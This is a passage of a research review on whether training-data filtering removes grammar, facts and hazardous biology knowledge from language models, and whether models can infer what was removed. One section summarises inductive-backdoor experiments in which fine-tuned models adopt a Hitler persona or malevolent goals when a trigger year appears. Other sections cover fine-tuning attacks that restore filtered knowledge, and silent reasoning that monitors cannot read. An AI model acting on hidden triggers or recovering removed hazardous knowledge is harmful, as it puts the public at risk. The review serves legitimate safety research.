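They also computed influence scores for the models trained on the full text. Many of the influential sentences that lacked the whole pattern again contained part of it. For instance, "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself".

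### Could missed examples explain the successes?

Sindlinger and colleagues question whether the earlier successes reflect real generalization. Short runs of words that survive the filter might be enough to lift a model somewhat above chance, and so might complete examples that the filter misses. When they checked their filter for sentences like "There are few cars" by hand, it had caught 78% of the examples, and they suspect that the misses helped keep accuracy at 91%. Leakage does not always keep accuracy high, though. The filter for sentences like "Which girls ran?" caught only 62%, and accuracy there fell below chance.

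Misra and Mahowald tested for leakage directly. In a hand-checked sample, their search had found 17 of 18 examples of the pattern. They assumed that it had missed 300 in the whole collection. To test whether so few could teach a model anything, they replaced 300 of the 2,448 real phrases with scrambled ones, left the rest in the text and trained new models. The scores on both the real and the scrambled word order were almost the same as without the scrambled phrases. This control is not perfect, because the rest of English supports the real word order, so 300 real phrases might teach more than 300 scrambled ones.

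The deletion of related patterns gives a better argument against missed examples as the explanation. Those deletions mattered much less when the model had direct examples to learn from. If the filtered models had learned from examples the filter missed, removing phrases like "a few plums" should have made little difference to them too, but it made a large one. Short runs of words don't explain the result well either, because simple models that predict each word from at most the three before it scored 0% on the main test.

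Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, made the most careful check for examples that a filter had missed. The argument in their title, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, holds that children hear too few examples of certain rules to learn them from experience, so some knowledge of grammar must be innate. Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 to 50 million words of mostly transcribed speech, roughly what a child hears by the age of five. Their filter removed direct evidence for two rules. The first governs questions such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", which made up 0.22% of sentences. The second governs which noun a word like "herself" refers to when there are several candidates, and the relevant sentences made up 0.067%. For each rule, they then read 1,000 of the remaining sentences most likely to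 be missed examples, and found none for the first rule and six for the second. They estimate that about 30 remained among 1.5 million sentences.

Transformers trained on 10 million words of filtered text scored 55.7% on the questions and 52.8% on "herself" and similar words. When Yang and colleagues put direct examples back at their natural rate, the scores were 55.0% and 53.4%. Since restoring these examples made so little difference, a few examples the filter missed can't account for the result.

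These scores are barely above chance, however, and the other doubt remains for the questions, because a simple model that looks at only five words at a time scored 60.7% on them after training on the same filtered text, better than the transformer. The transformers did learn something about "herself" that such a model did not, scoring 65.1% after training on 50 million words, against 43.1% for the five-word model. But that score averages 79.9% on sentences like "The boy said the girl likes herself" and 50.3%, about chance, on sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself".

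Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain the results for "a beautiful five days" or those of Yang and colleagues, though Yang's results are weak evidence of recomposition even if nothing leaked. Leakage has not been ruled out for the original fifteen filters. Jumelet and the other designers made them delete too much rather than too little, but Dai and colleagues, who reused them, did not check by hand how much they missed.

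### From grammar to hazardous knowledge

The grammar experiments show that a model can still learn something that a filter removed from its training text. They do not show how often a hazardous ability would survive filtering, because grammar is an unusually easy case for recomposition. Its rules are general, and nearly every sentence a model reads provides practice in some of them. For each phrase like "beautiful five days" that Misra and Mahowald deleted, the text contained about 25 phrases like "a few plums", and those were only one source of support for the deleted pattern. The result of a particular laboratory experiment has no such support, because the experiment could have come out differently and even a large amount of other text may not show which result occurred.

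Sindlinger and colleagues ran a comparable test on harmless facts, such as which city is the capital of Poland. For each fact that the full model knew, they deleted every sentence that named both the city and the country, and for less common names also the sentences that mentioned only one of the two. Of the roughly 113 facts that the full model knew, the filtered model lost 52, or nearly half. Accuracy on all 601 facts fell only from 18.8% to 15.1%, because the deletions also removed wrong answers that had competed with the right ones, and the filtered model got some facts right that the full model had missed. The small drop in accuracy is therefore not good evidence that facts survive deletion better than grammar does. The filtered model may also have guessed some of the facts it kept, since the test supplies a list of possible answers and a model can pick a frequently mentioned name without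 knowing the fact.

The grammar tests are also easy to pass. A model only has to assign one sentence a slightly higher probability than another, whereas someone who wanted to misuse a model would need it to produce a long and correct set of instructions. Misra and Mahowald did not test whether their models could interpret the phrases to which they gave higher probability. On the other hand, none of the filtered models in these studies had more than about 360 million weights, and a larger model might infer more from the same text.

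Grammar is a poor guide to the precise, rarely documented hazardous knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to suit. It is a better guide to general laboratory methods and ways of reasoning about chemistry. These appear throughout permitted scientific writing, so a model will probably acquire them whatever a filter removes.

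## Can a model work out a fact that was removed from its training data?

A filter can delete every statement of a fact and still leave clues to it in other documents. These clues may be few and scattered, unlike the evidence for a rule of grammar, and the model must connect them without having any of them in its prompt, which is called out-of-context reasoning. Models from 2024 did this in some experiments and failed completely in others. Newer models are much better at linking facts they already know, but no model can reliably work out a fact that the remaining data does not determine.

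### Locating City 50337

The hidden-city experiment in *Connecting the Dots* used five famous cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues gave each a meaningless name such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 25,225 short questions and answers about them, none of which linked a meaningless name to the real one. About half gave the distance to a known city, such as 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and the rest gave a compass direction. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that it would not match a figure the model had memorised.

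Three distances are enough in principle to locate a city. One distance places it on a circle around a known city, a second narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third decides between them. Using many distances averages out most of the random error. If σ is the typical error of one distance and n known cities lie in all directions, the remaining error along each axis of the map is about

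σ√(2/n)

Here σ is about 120 km and n is 500, which gives about 8 km. The training data as a whole therefore locates City 50337 precisely, although no single document does.

GPT-3.5 had to answer the test questions immediately, with no written reasoning and no training examples in its prompt. When asked which city a number stood for, it named the right one 56% of the time. To check whether it was naming famous cities at random, the researchers also measured how often it gave the same answer when asked about the other numbers. With five cities to choose from, that baseline cannot be much above 20%. The model could also use the inferred city to answer other questions. When it had to pick a common dish in the hidden city from five options, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong ones, it gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

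GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning did no better than the baseline when given up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, so the fine-tuned models probably identified the cities during training. GPT-4 did better on these questions, and its typical error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5.

The set-up made the task easier, however. The researchers told the model in the prompt that each number was a code for a real city. They also chose famous cities, because GPT-3.5 tended to identify Ankara's code as Istanbul, even when its training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The models also had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France, so they extracted much less information than the data contained. Their pretraining data included a great deal about Paris, so they only had to work out that a number referred to a familiar place, which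 is easier than working out something their training data had never covered.

Two other tasks relied less on recognising something familiar. In the coin task, each document reported a single flip. Some coins landed on one side 70% of the time and others 80%, and telling the two apart with 90% reliability takes at least 122 flips. When asked directly, every model preferred 80%, whichever coins it had trained on. But models trained on the 80% coins preferred it more strongly, so the models had absorbed the information even though their answers barely showed it. The researchers could use this difference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.

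In the function task, each document showed one input and one output of an unknown function, such as 19 and 6 for "divide by three and round down". GPT-3.5 could write out most of the simple functions, including x + 883, but struggled with more complex ones. When it had to apply one inferred function to the result of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of that generation were unlikely to infer anything that mattered for safety, since this would take much more complex reasoning.

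### Facts that a model knows but does not connect

Other experiments from the same period found almost no out-of-context reasoning. In *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on facts about invented people. For example, the training data might say that one person was born in 2000 and that a second was born in the same year. They then asked the models when the second person was born. A model with 13 billion weights got 5% right, the same as guessing among the 20 possible years. It got 100% right when both facts were in its prompt. Putting the two facts next to each other in the training text raised the score only to 6%. The model did slightly better when the link was a translation, recalling birth years for the German versions of English names 18% of the time.

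The model in Hu and colleagues' test had to link two separate facts about unfamiliar people, whereas City 50337 had thousands of clues that all pointed to one familiar answer. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) examines this kind of linking more closely. It calls a question "two-hop" if answering it takes two facts in sequence. In the main experiment, one training document might say that Russ is married to Hay and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models, which included GPT-4o, learned each fact perfectly. They also trained on 450 similar cases in which the two-hop question came with its answer. But they did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born.

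Balesni and colleagues then replaced one of the invented facts with a real one. For example, they taught a model that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Accuracy rose to about 20%. The model knew the real fact only about 65% of the time, so it connected the two facts in perhaps a third of the cases where it could have. It also connected two invented facts if both appeared in the same training document. Filtering out documents that contain both facts needed for a hazardous inference may therefore make a model less likely to draw it, even if each fact remains in other documents. This applies at least to models like these, which answer without writing out intermediate steps.

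Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem is how a model stores the connecting item. A transformer processes its input through a series of layers, so to answer the question about Russ's spouse, it has to look up "Hay" in one layer and use it in a later layer to look up the city. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and the internal form it learns for that may be useless as the starting point for another look-up.

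*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found evidence for this explanation. Shi taught models new facts, such as that a person had become a citizen of Japan, and then asked two-hop questions, such as who the head of state of that person's country was. The models could repeat the new facts 97–100% of the time but answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions correctly. They often gave the connecting item, here "Japan", as the answer. Shi then overwrote the model's internal state at that point with the state it has when it reads the new country's name in an ordinary sentence. This roughly doubled one model's accuracy without further training. Accuracy rose to 62–71% with a training method that directly produces this state.

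The same models answered 51–54% of comparable questions about facts from their original training, compared with 30% for new facts. Fine-tuning experiments may therefore underestimate what a model can do with facts it learned in pretraining, where most filtering takes place. However, some pretraining documents may have contained the answers to the two-hop questions outright, which could have raised the scores for those facts.

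### Longer chains in newer models

More recent models can link several facts without writing out their reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, wrote questions that join unrelated facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). A document is unlikely to state the answer to such a question, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, while Gemini 3 Pro got 60%, along with 34% of the three-hop questions. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Gemini's two-hop score was 46% without filler, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question that apparently allowed more computation.

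By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage roughly four or five hops, according to Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (2026). One question asked the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in 30% of its attempts. When the question described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace, Astra's accuracy fell to 20% and Sol's to zero. The test was informal, with 24 prompts, but Subramani invented many of them, so Astra is unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

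Subramani suggests that Astra's design may help because the model passes information through some of its layers more than once. A second pass would give it another chance to look up a fact after finding the connecting item, the step at which Balesni and colleagues think earlier models failed.

Larger test suites show a similar jump. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues tested 14 models on 43 sets of tasks without letting them write out any reasoning. GPT-5.5 answered half of the questions that take a person about three minutes, and the task length at which models succeed half the time had doubled roughly every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that this length is probably 15 to 40 minutes for Astra. The same team had earlier expected models to reach about 30 minutes by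 the end of the decade.

The ability does not appear early in ordinary pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text on about the simplest possible two-hop question. The models had to follow a link to a person and then retrieve a birth year. Most stayed near the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the best reached about 50%. Researchers who study filtering usually train models of this size or smaller, so their models may miss inferences that a leading model would make easily.

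### Harmless facts that point to a persona

Scattered clues can also change how a model behaves. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 90 details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. Each detail was harmless and none identified Hitler on its own, yet the model adopted a Hitler persona and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In a milder case, a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century.

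They also created what they call an inductive backdoor. An ordinary backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns from examples that pair a trigger with that behaviour. In an inductive backdoor, the model infers both the trigger and the behaviour from other data. The researchers trained a model only on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in that film.

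A filter that judges each document separately would pass all 90 biographical details, because they are harmful only in combination. The models needed knowledge of Hitler and the Terminator films, which they had from pretraining. They inferred from the fine-tuning data which character to play, much as GPT-3.5 inferred the city from the distances. If a pretraining filter had removed everything about the character, the same details might have had little effect, but Betley and colleagues did not test this.

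### Reasoning in writing

Most of these experiments made models answer immediately, but in practice people usually let a model write out its reasoning first. Writing out the reasoning removes the difficulty that Balesni and colleagues describe. Once a model has written "Russ is married to Hay", the name "Hay" is part of its input, and the model can recall Hay's birthplace as if asked about Hay directly. In Balesni and colleagues' main experiment, models did no better than chance when they answered immediately but were largely accurate when they wrote out the steps. According to Ward and colleagues, most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 have come from written reasoning.

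Writing out facts before answering helps only if the model can recall them. Hu and colleagues trained a model to do this, and its accuracy on whether two people were born in the same year rose from chance level (about 50%) to 93.5%, because it could recall each person's birth year. On the question that required first finding someone else with the same birth year, it never recalled the right person and still scored only 7.5%. Hu and colleagues connect this to the "reversal curse", in which models that have learned "A is B" tend not to know that B is A. Written reasoning may also help little with evidence like the coin flips, since a model is unlikely to remember hundreds of individual results to list and count.

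A developer who tests a filtered model by asking for immediate answers could therefore conclude that a fact is gone when the model could work it out in a few sentences. Written reasoning has a safety advantage because a person or another program can read the steps. Silent inference lacks this advantage, and the results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that it is becoming more common.

### Theorems nobody had written down

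New mathematical proofs show how far reasoning can go beyond the training data. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also lists proofs that separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty, and a series of solved problems in combinatorics, all within ten days. These proofs were absent from the training data because nobody had found them yet, not because a filter had removed them, and this rules out leakage more firmly than any filter could.

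Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat. The systems could draw on everything mathematicians had published, including partial results on the same problems. In an earlier case, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. Zhang (2026), *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, quotes the MIT researcher Sendhil Mullainathan, who called that result a real conceptual advance that introduced small new abstractions but still drew together ideas already in the literature.

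Deleting a theorem from the training data therefore gives little lasting protection if the model still learns the mathematics from which the theorem follows. A strong enough model can derive it, and rediscovering a known result should usually be easier than proving an open conjecture. But mathematics is an especially favourable case for rediscovery, because a proof needs no laboratory and a computer can check it, so a model can try many approaches and discard the ones that fail.

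### Derivable and contingent knowledge

A model can derive a theorem that was removed from its training data, because the theorem follows from other things the model has learned. But some facts, such as the year a particular person was born, do not follow from any general principle. If the remaining data contains no evidence of such a fact, a more intelligent model is no better able to work it out than a less intelligent one.

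This limit can be stated exactly. Let D be the permitted data and Y the answer to a question about the excluded fact. A perfect reasoner would choose whichever answer y the data makes most probable, so no model can expect to be right more often than

max_y P(Y = y | D)

For a theorem, D implies the answer, so the limit is 1. For an invented person's birth year in Hu and colleagues' data, with every clue removed, 20 years are equally likely, so the limit is 1/20, or 5%. The chance of getting three unrelated birth years right is (1/20)³, or 1 in 8,000. A task that depends on several such facts can therefore be nearly impossible, even for a model that understands everything else about it. Better reasoning brings a model closer to the limit, but only new evidence, such as a search result or an experiment, can raise the limit.

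Many facts fall between the two kinds. Physical law fixes the boiling point of a new compound, for instance, but calculating it accurately may be harder than measuring it. Whether a fact can be derived also depends on what else is in the data. A person's birth year can be derived if one document gives their age at death and another gives the date they died. To exclude the birth year, the filter has to remove the direct statement and enough of this indirect evidence to prevent the derivation.

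A model may be able to work out some parts of a scientific theory but not others. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses Einstein's general relativity as a case study. Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher, accepts that a current language model could plausibly derive the theory's consequences if given Einstein's premises. But the premises could not be deduced from earlier theory, and there was too little data to find them as a statistical pattern. Einstein had to propose an explanation that went beyond the evidence, and Zahavy argues that language models lack the mechanism to do this. If this is right, removing a theory's basic assumptions from training data could do more to prevent a model from working out the theory than removing its consequences. However, Zahavy argues from one historical case and does not test a model that has never read about relativity.

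### Models trained only on old text

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test of this in February 2026. A developer would train a model only on knowledge available in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. The cutoff date would act as a filter, removing the discovery and everything written about it later.

Early attempts have mostly failed. Zhang describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it both observations that led to quantum theory and the thought experiment about a falling lift that helped Einstein develop general relativity. One answer about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. More often, the model's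 answers imitated the language of old physics texts without showing an understanding of how the phenomena were related.

This is weak evidence about what a leading model would do. Far less text survives from before 1900 than a current model trains on, so a historical model may be worse at reasoning. Zhang also describes an experiment that points to a more specific weakness. Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different and incorrect law of gravity for each system.

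If a model with a 1911 cutoff produced general relativity, the researchers would first have to show that no later account of the theory was in its training data. Historical documents often carry wrong dates, and digitisation errors can mix in later material. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s.

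## How well does filtering remove dangerous knowledge from language models?

The strongest evidence for data exclusion comes from studies that removed a scientific subject from the training text and trained language models from scratch on the rest. These subjects are a favourable case for filtering because they contain many experimental results that do not follow from general principles. In the most thorough public study, the filtered models did about as well as guessing on fill-in questions about the removed subject, with no measurable loss on unrelated tests. But the models were small and had to answer without reasoning first, and researchers disagree about whether the result would hold for a leading model.

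### Models with a gap in their biology

O'Brien and colleagues built the filter for *Deep Ignorance* from 24,453 documents that other researchers had collected as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge related to biological weapons. A language model extracted key terms from these documents, and the filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. The researchers trained the classifier that reviews flagged documents on 198,184 examples, including ordinary biology documents so that it would learn to distinguish them from the stand-in documents.

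They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text for comparison. The final stage of training, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, contained a larger share of instructional and specialist text. The stricter filter dropped every flagged document without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The milder filter did the same in the main stage, but in the final stage it dropped only the flagged documents that the classifier also judged unsafe, which made up 4.96% of documents in that stage. It replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had approved, so that the models still saw a similar amount of science.

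The classifier cleared nearly half of the documents that the word list had flagged in the last stage. The stricter filter removed these documents too, so it also removed a good deal of harmless biology text.

The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Random guessing would score 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they made two harder versions. For the first, they discarded the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 fill-in questions that never present the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and checked whether the correct answer scored highest.

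The filtered models scored close to chance on the fill-in questions. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking, which further trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of harmful text, worked slightly better there. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic subjects outside biology, and they kept most of their high-school and college biology knowledge.

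### Attempts to restore the knowledge

A low score could mean that a model lacks the knowledge or has it but does not show it. To find out which, O'Brien and colleagues tried to bring the knowledge back.

The researchers first fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents themselves, going through them twice. This took about 10,000 training steps, 305 million tokens and 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models improved but still performed well below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

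In a second test, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions did not change. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. If they had only been suppressing it, unrelated changes to their weights would probably have exposed some of it, as happened with circuit breaking.

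O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a high barrier. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of the models' original training data, and anyone able to run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers expect good documents to be harder to obtain than computing power. The WMDP benchmarks and their document collections cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble.

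Attacks that changed only the prompt had mixed results. When the prompt contained 16 sample questions with answers, the filtered models revealed less than the unfiltered model but more than the models with circuit breaking. Filtering did better than circuit breaking, on average, against computer-optimised prompts. Directly altering the models' internal activity raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly far but had no such effect on the fill-in questions. The researchers suspect that this attack brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, not knowledge of biology.

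Filtering did not stop models from answering questions when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was both fine-tuned and given the abstract.

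The researchers also tried to reduce the models' dangerous knowledge further by having a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with false information and adding the results to the last stage of training. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents should not teach true facts, so the researchers suspect that familiarity with the language of biology helped the models guess. A rise in a filtered model's score therefore does not prove that the missing knowledge has returned.

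### A smaller reduction at Anthropic

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic aimed at a wider target, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had a smaller effect. They trained pairs of models of an undisclosed "medium" size, one on filtered and one on unfiltered text, and tested them on multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, they compared only the parts above chance:

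(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Chen and colleagues report that filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by 33%, leaving two thirds of it. The filtered model's scores on tests of prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly.

The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge to begin with. If every answer comes from either knowledge or a blind guess, its score of 33.7% implies knowledge of about 12% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% implies about 8%. That remaining 8% may come from documents the filter missed, or from general chemistry that helped the model rule out wrong options, which would be a mild form of recomposition. It may also come from shortcuts such as the length of the answers. If shortcuts added 3 points to both scores, real knowledge fell from 5.7 points above chance to 2.8, or by about half,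 and the 33% figure understates the effect.

Each explanation would call for a different response from a developer. A better classifier would reduce leakage, and better questions would remove the shortcuts. But if the model was working out answers from general science, the developer could lower the score further only by removing some of that science from the training data. Chen and colleagues did not run an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

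The filter probably let some material through. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, using examples written by a language model. The most accurate method gave a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, written instructions on what to flag, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data. When they used it to recheck documents that a small classifier had flagged, this combined filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the hazardous questions. They think this may be because the real training documents differed too much from the artificial examples. In the end they used the small classifier alone, with a threshold at which scores did not drop significantly on any of the harmless tests.

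This may explain part of the difference from *Deep Ignorance*, where the researchers deliberately removed too much. The two studies also used different questions and models, so their scores are not directly comparable.

### Filtering single tokens

When a useful page contains a harmful sentence, a filter that works on whole documents must either remove the page or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford avoid this problem by filtering individual tokens. They could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a harmless substitute. Because medicine is closely related to biology, they could also check whether a filter removed medical knowledge without removing biology.

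To label tokens as medical, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They found 600 medical features in an existing model. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them, or if it weakly activates one and is next to a token already labelled. The second rule extends the label from "catheter" to the whole phrase "insert the catheter". Labelling all the training text this way would have taken too much compute, so they labelled a sample and trained a small classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security, depending on the words around it.

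Training then either hides the marked tokens from the model, which is called removal, or lets the model see them without learning to predict them. Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million weights at many thresholds, filtering between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering damaged biology ability less than document filtering did.

They report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown". They measured how well a filtered model with 1.8 billion weights predicted the text of medical research articles, then estimated that an unfiltered model could predict the same text equally well with less than a 7,000th of the computation the filtered model had used. For document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold.

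The slowdown grew with model size because extra computation improved the filtered models more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Suppose that prediction error on medical text falls as A·C^(−a) for unfiltered models and as B·C^(−b) for filtered ones, where C is the computation used in training. Setting the two errors equal gives a slowdown of

S = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

Rathi and Radford found that b is smaller than a, so the slowdown S grows with training compute C. If b were half of a, for example, using 100 times more compute would make the slowdown 10 times larger. As training grows, an unfiltered model sees more medical text, while the additional text a filtered model sees is all non-medical.

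As long as b is above zero, larger filtered models are still better at medical text than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Someone worried about misuse would care more about what a filtered model can do than about the size of that gap.

The 7,000 figure also warrants caution because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve below the smallest model Rathi and Radford trained, since they describe their models as spanning two orders of magnitude in computation. The measure also favours their method, as they acknowledge, because a model that was never trained to predict medical words will give them a low probability whatever else it has learned.

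They therefore also tested the largest models with questions. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology but did not affect other subjects. In written answers to common health questions, the token-filtered models made errors such as calling bone cysts a type of bacteria, and another language model rated them at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model.

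The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. A simple classifier applied to their internal activity could separate medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as in an unfiltered model, but it struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford think the models mainly distinguished words they had been trained on from words they had not. This was enough for them to learn to refuse medical questions. After training on examples of refusal, the models trained with medical tokens removed refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions.

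When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold could compensate for a poor classifier if the model was large enough.

### Did the models rebuild what was missing?

In all three studies, models kept most of their knowledge of neighbouring science, and in two they scored near chance on questions about the removed subject. If these models could easily work out the missing facts from general biology, the scores should have been higher. Recomposition therefore contributed little to the scores, perhaps because many of the facts could not be derived from the remaining text.

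However, the filters also removed many of the pieces a model would need to recompose the knowledge. The stricter filter in *Deep Ignorance* dropped any document with two listed terms, and those documents probably included much of the indirect evidence. Linguists who deleted grammatical patterns mostly left related patterns in place, and their models did worse when those were removed too. A broad filter can likewise prevent recomposition by removing the material it depends on, but its success is little evidence of what a narrow filter would do.

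The models' small size is a more serious limitation. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio questions, and they note that their models perform worse than other open models of similar size. In the tests described earlier, models with up to 8 billion weights could barely connect two facts they had learned without writing out their reasoning. A model this weak would probably fail to derive a missing fact even if the remaining text implied it.

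The tests also gave the models little chance to derive answers. The fill-in questions measure the probability of a fixed answer, so the model cannot write out its reasoning, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models to follow instructions or to reason at length. Rathi and Radford did let their models write answers, but a model with 1.8 billion weights that confuses cysts with bacteria is not a good test of medical reasoning. Most of the questions also test knowledge of particular facts rather than whether a model could work out how to achieve a practical result, perhaps by a method that the removed documents never described.

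A reader replying to O'Brien (2026) in the forum thread *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* made a similar objection. The reader argued that a filtered model may not be able to explain how to build a bomb, but could perhaps design a device with the same effect if someone described the effect without using the word "bomb". General physics, engineering, news reports and fiction might together contain enough "shadows" of the missing knowledge. The reader conceded that language models had so far been poor at this kind of invention. O'Brien and colleagues did not report testing such indirect requests.

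A better test would be to train a much more capable model on filtered text and compare its answers with and without long written reasoning. If reasoning raised its score on the removed subject, the researchers would still have to check that the reasoning was not just helping the model recall documents the filter had missed. No public study has done this with a model near the frontier.

### The dispute over frontier scale

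Early in 2026, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained why the company did not consider filtering the right approach to chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted that a model cannot reveal dangerous knowledge it lacks, but removing only information directly related to these weapons had a relatively small effect on the models' abilities. Broader filtering had mixed results, and Wei thought that making it work would probably mean removing so much biology and chemistry that the models would become much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic preferred classifiers that monitor users' questions and the model's answers.

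In a forum discussion, a *Deep Ignorance* co-author replied that this account lacked the details needed to judge it. Wei had not said how thorough the filter was, whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with harmless biology, or whether the tests resembled a textbook or real research. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run the experiments at full scale or extrapolated from smaller ones. The co-author's own team had reached near-chance scores without much loss of college biology knowledge, and had found that replacing the removed documents with other biology repaired most of the damage.

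To reduce the harm to science, the co-author also suggested that a developer could train one filtered model for the public, then train a copy on the removed material and offer that copy only to registered specialists. Rathi and Radford made a similar proposal and found that a developer could add the material back fairly efficiently. This would help the scientists Wei was worried about, but it would not stop the public model from searching for the information or working it out.

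Other participants disagreed about whether a more capable model would infer what was missing. One thought it plausible that better generalization makes filtering less effective, and another replied that there seemed to be no evidence for this. Both views have some support. The newest models are much better at combining several facts without writing out their reasoning, so they may be able to make inferences that a model with 6.9 billion weights could not. But in the only published trend with size, Rathi and Radford's filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as they grew. That trend stops at 1.8 billion weights, and Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses.

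Another participant argued that filtering is redundant in a model with internet access, because even a perfectly filtered model could look the information up. The developer would therefore need monitoring anyway, and effective monitoring would make the filter unnecessary. Rathi and Radford give a reason to keep both. A model that has to work through an unfamiliar subject in writing produces much more text for a monitor to inspect than one that can answer from memory. This argument applies only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without a monitor.

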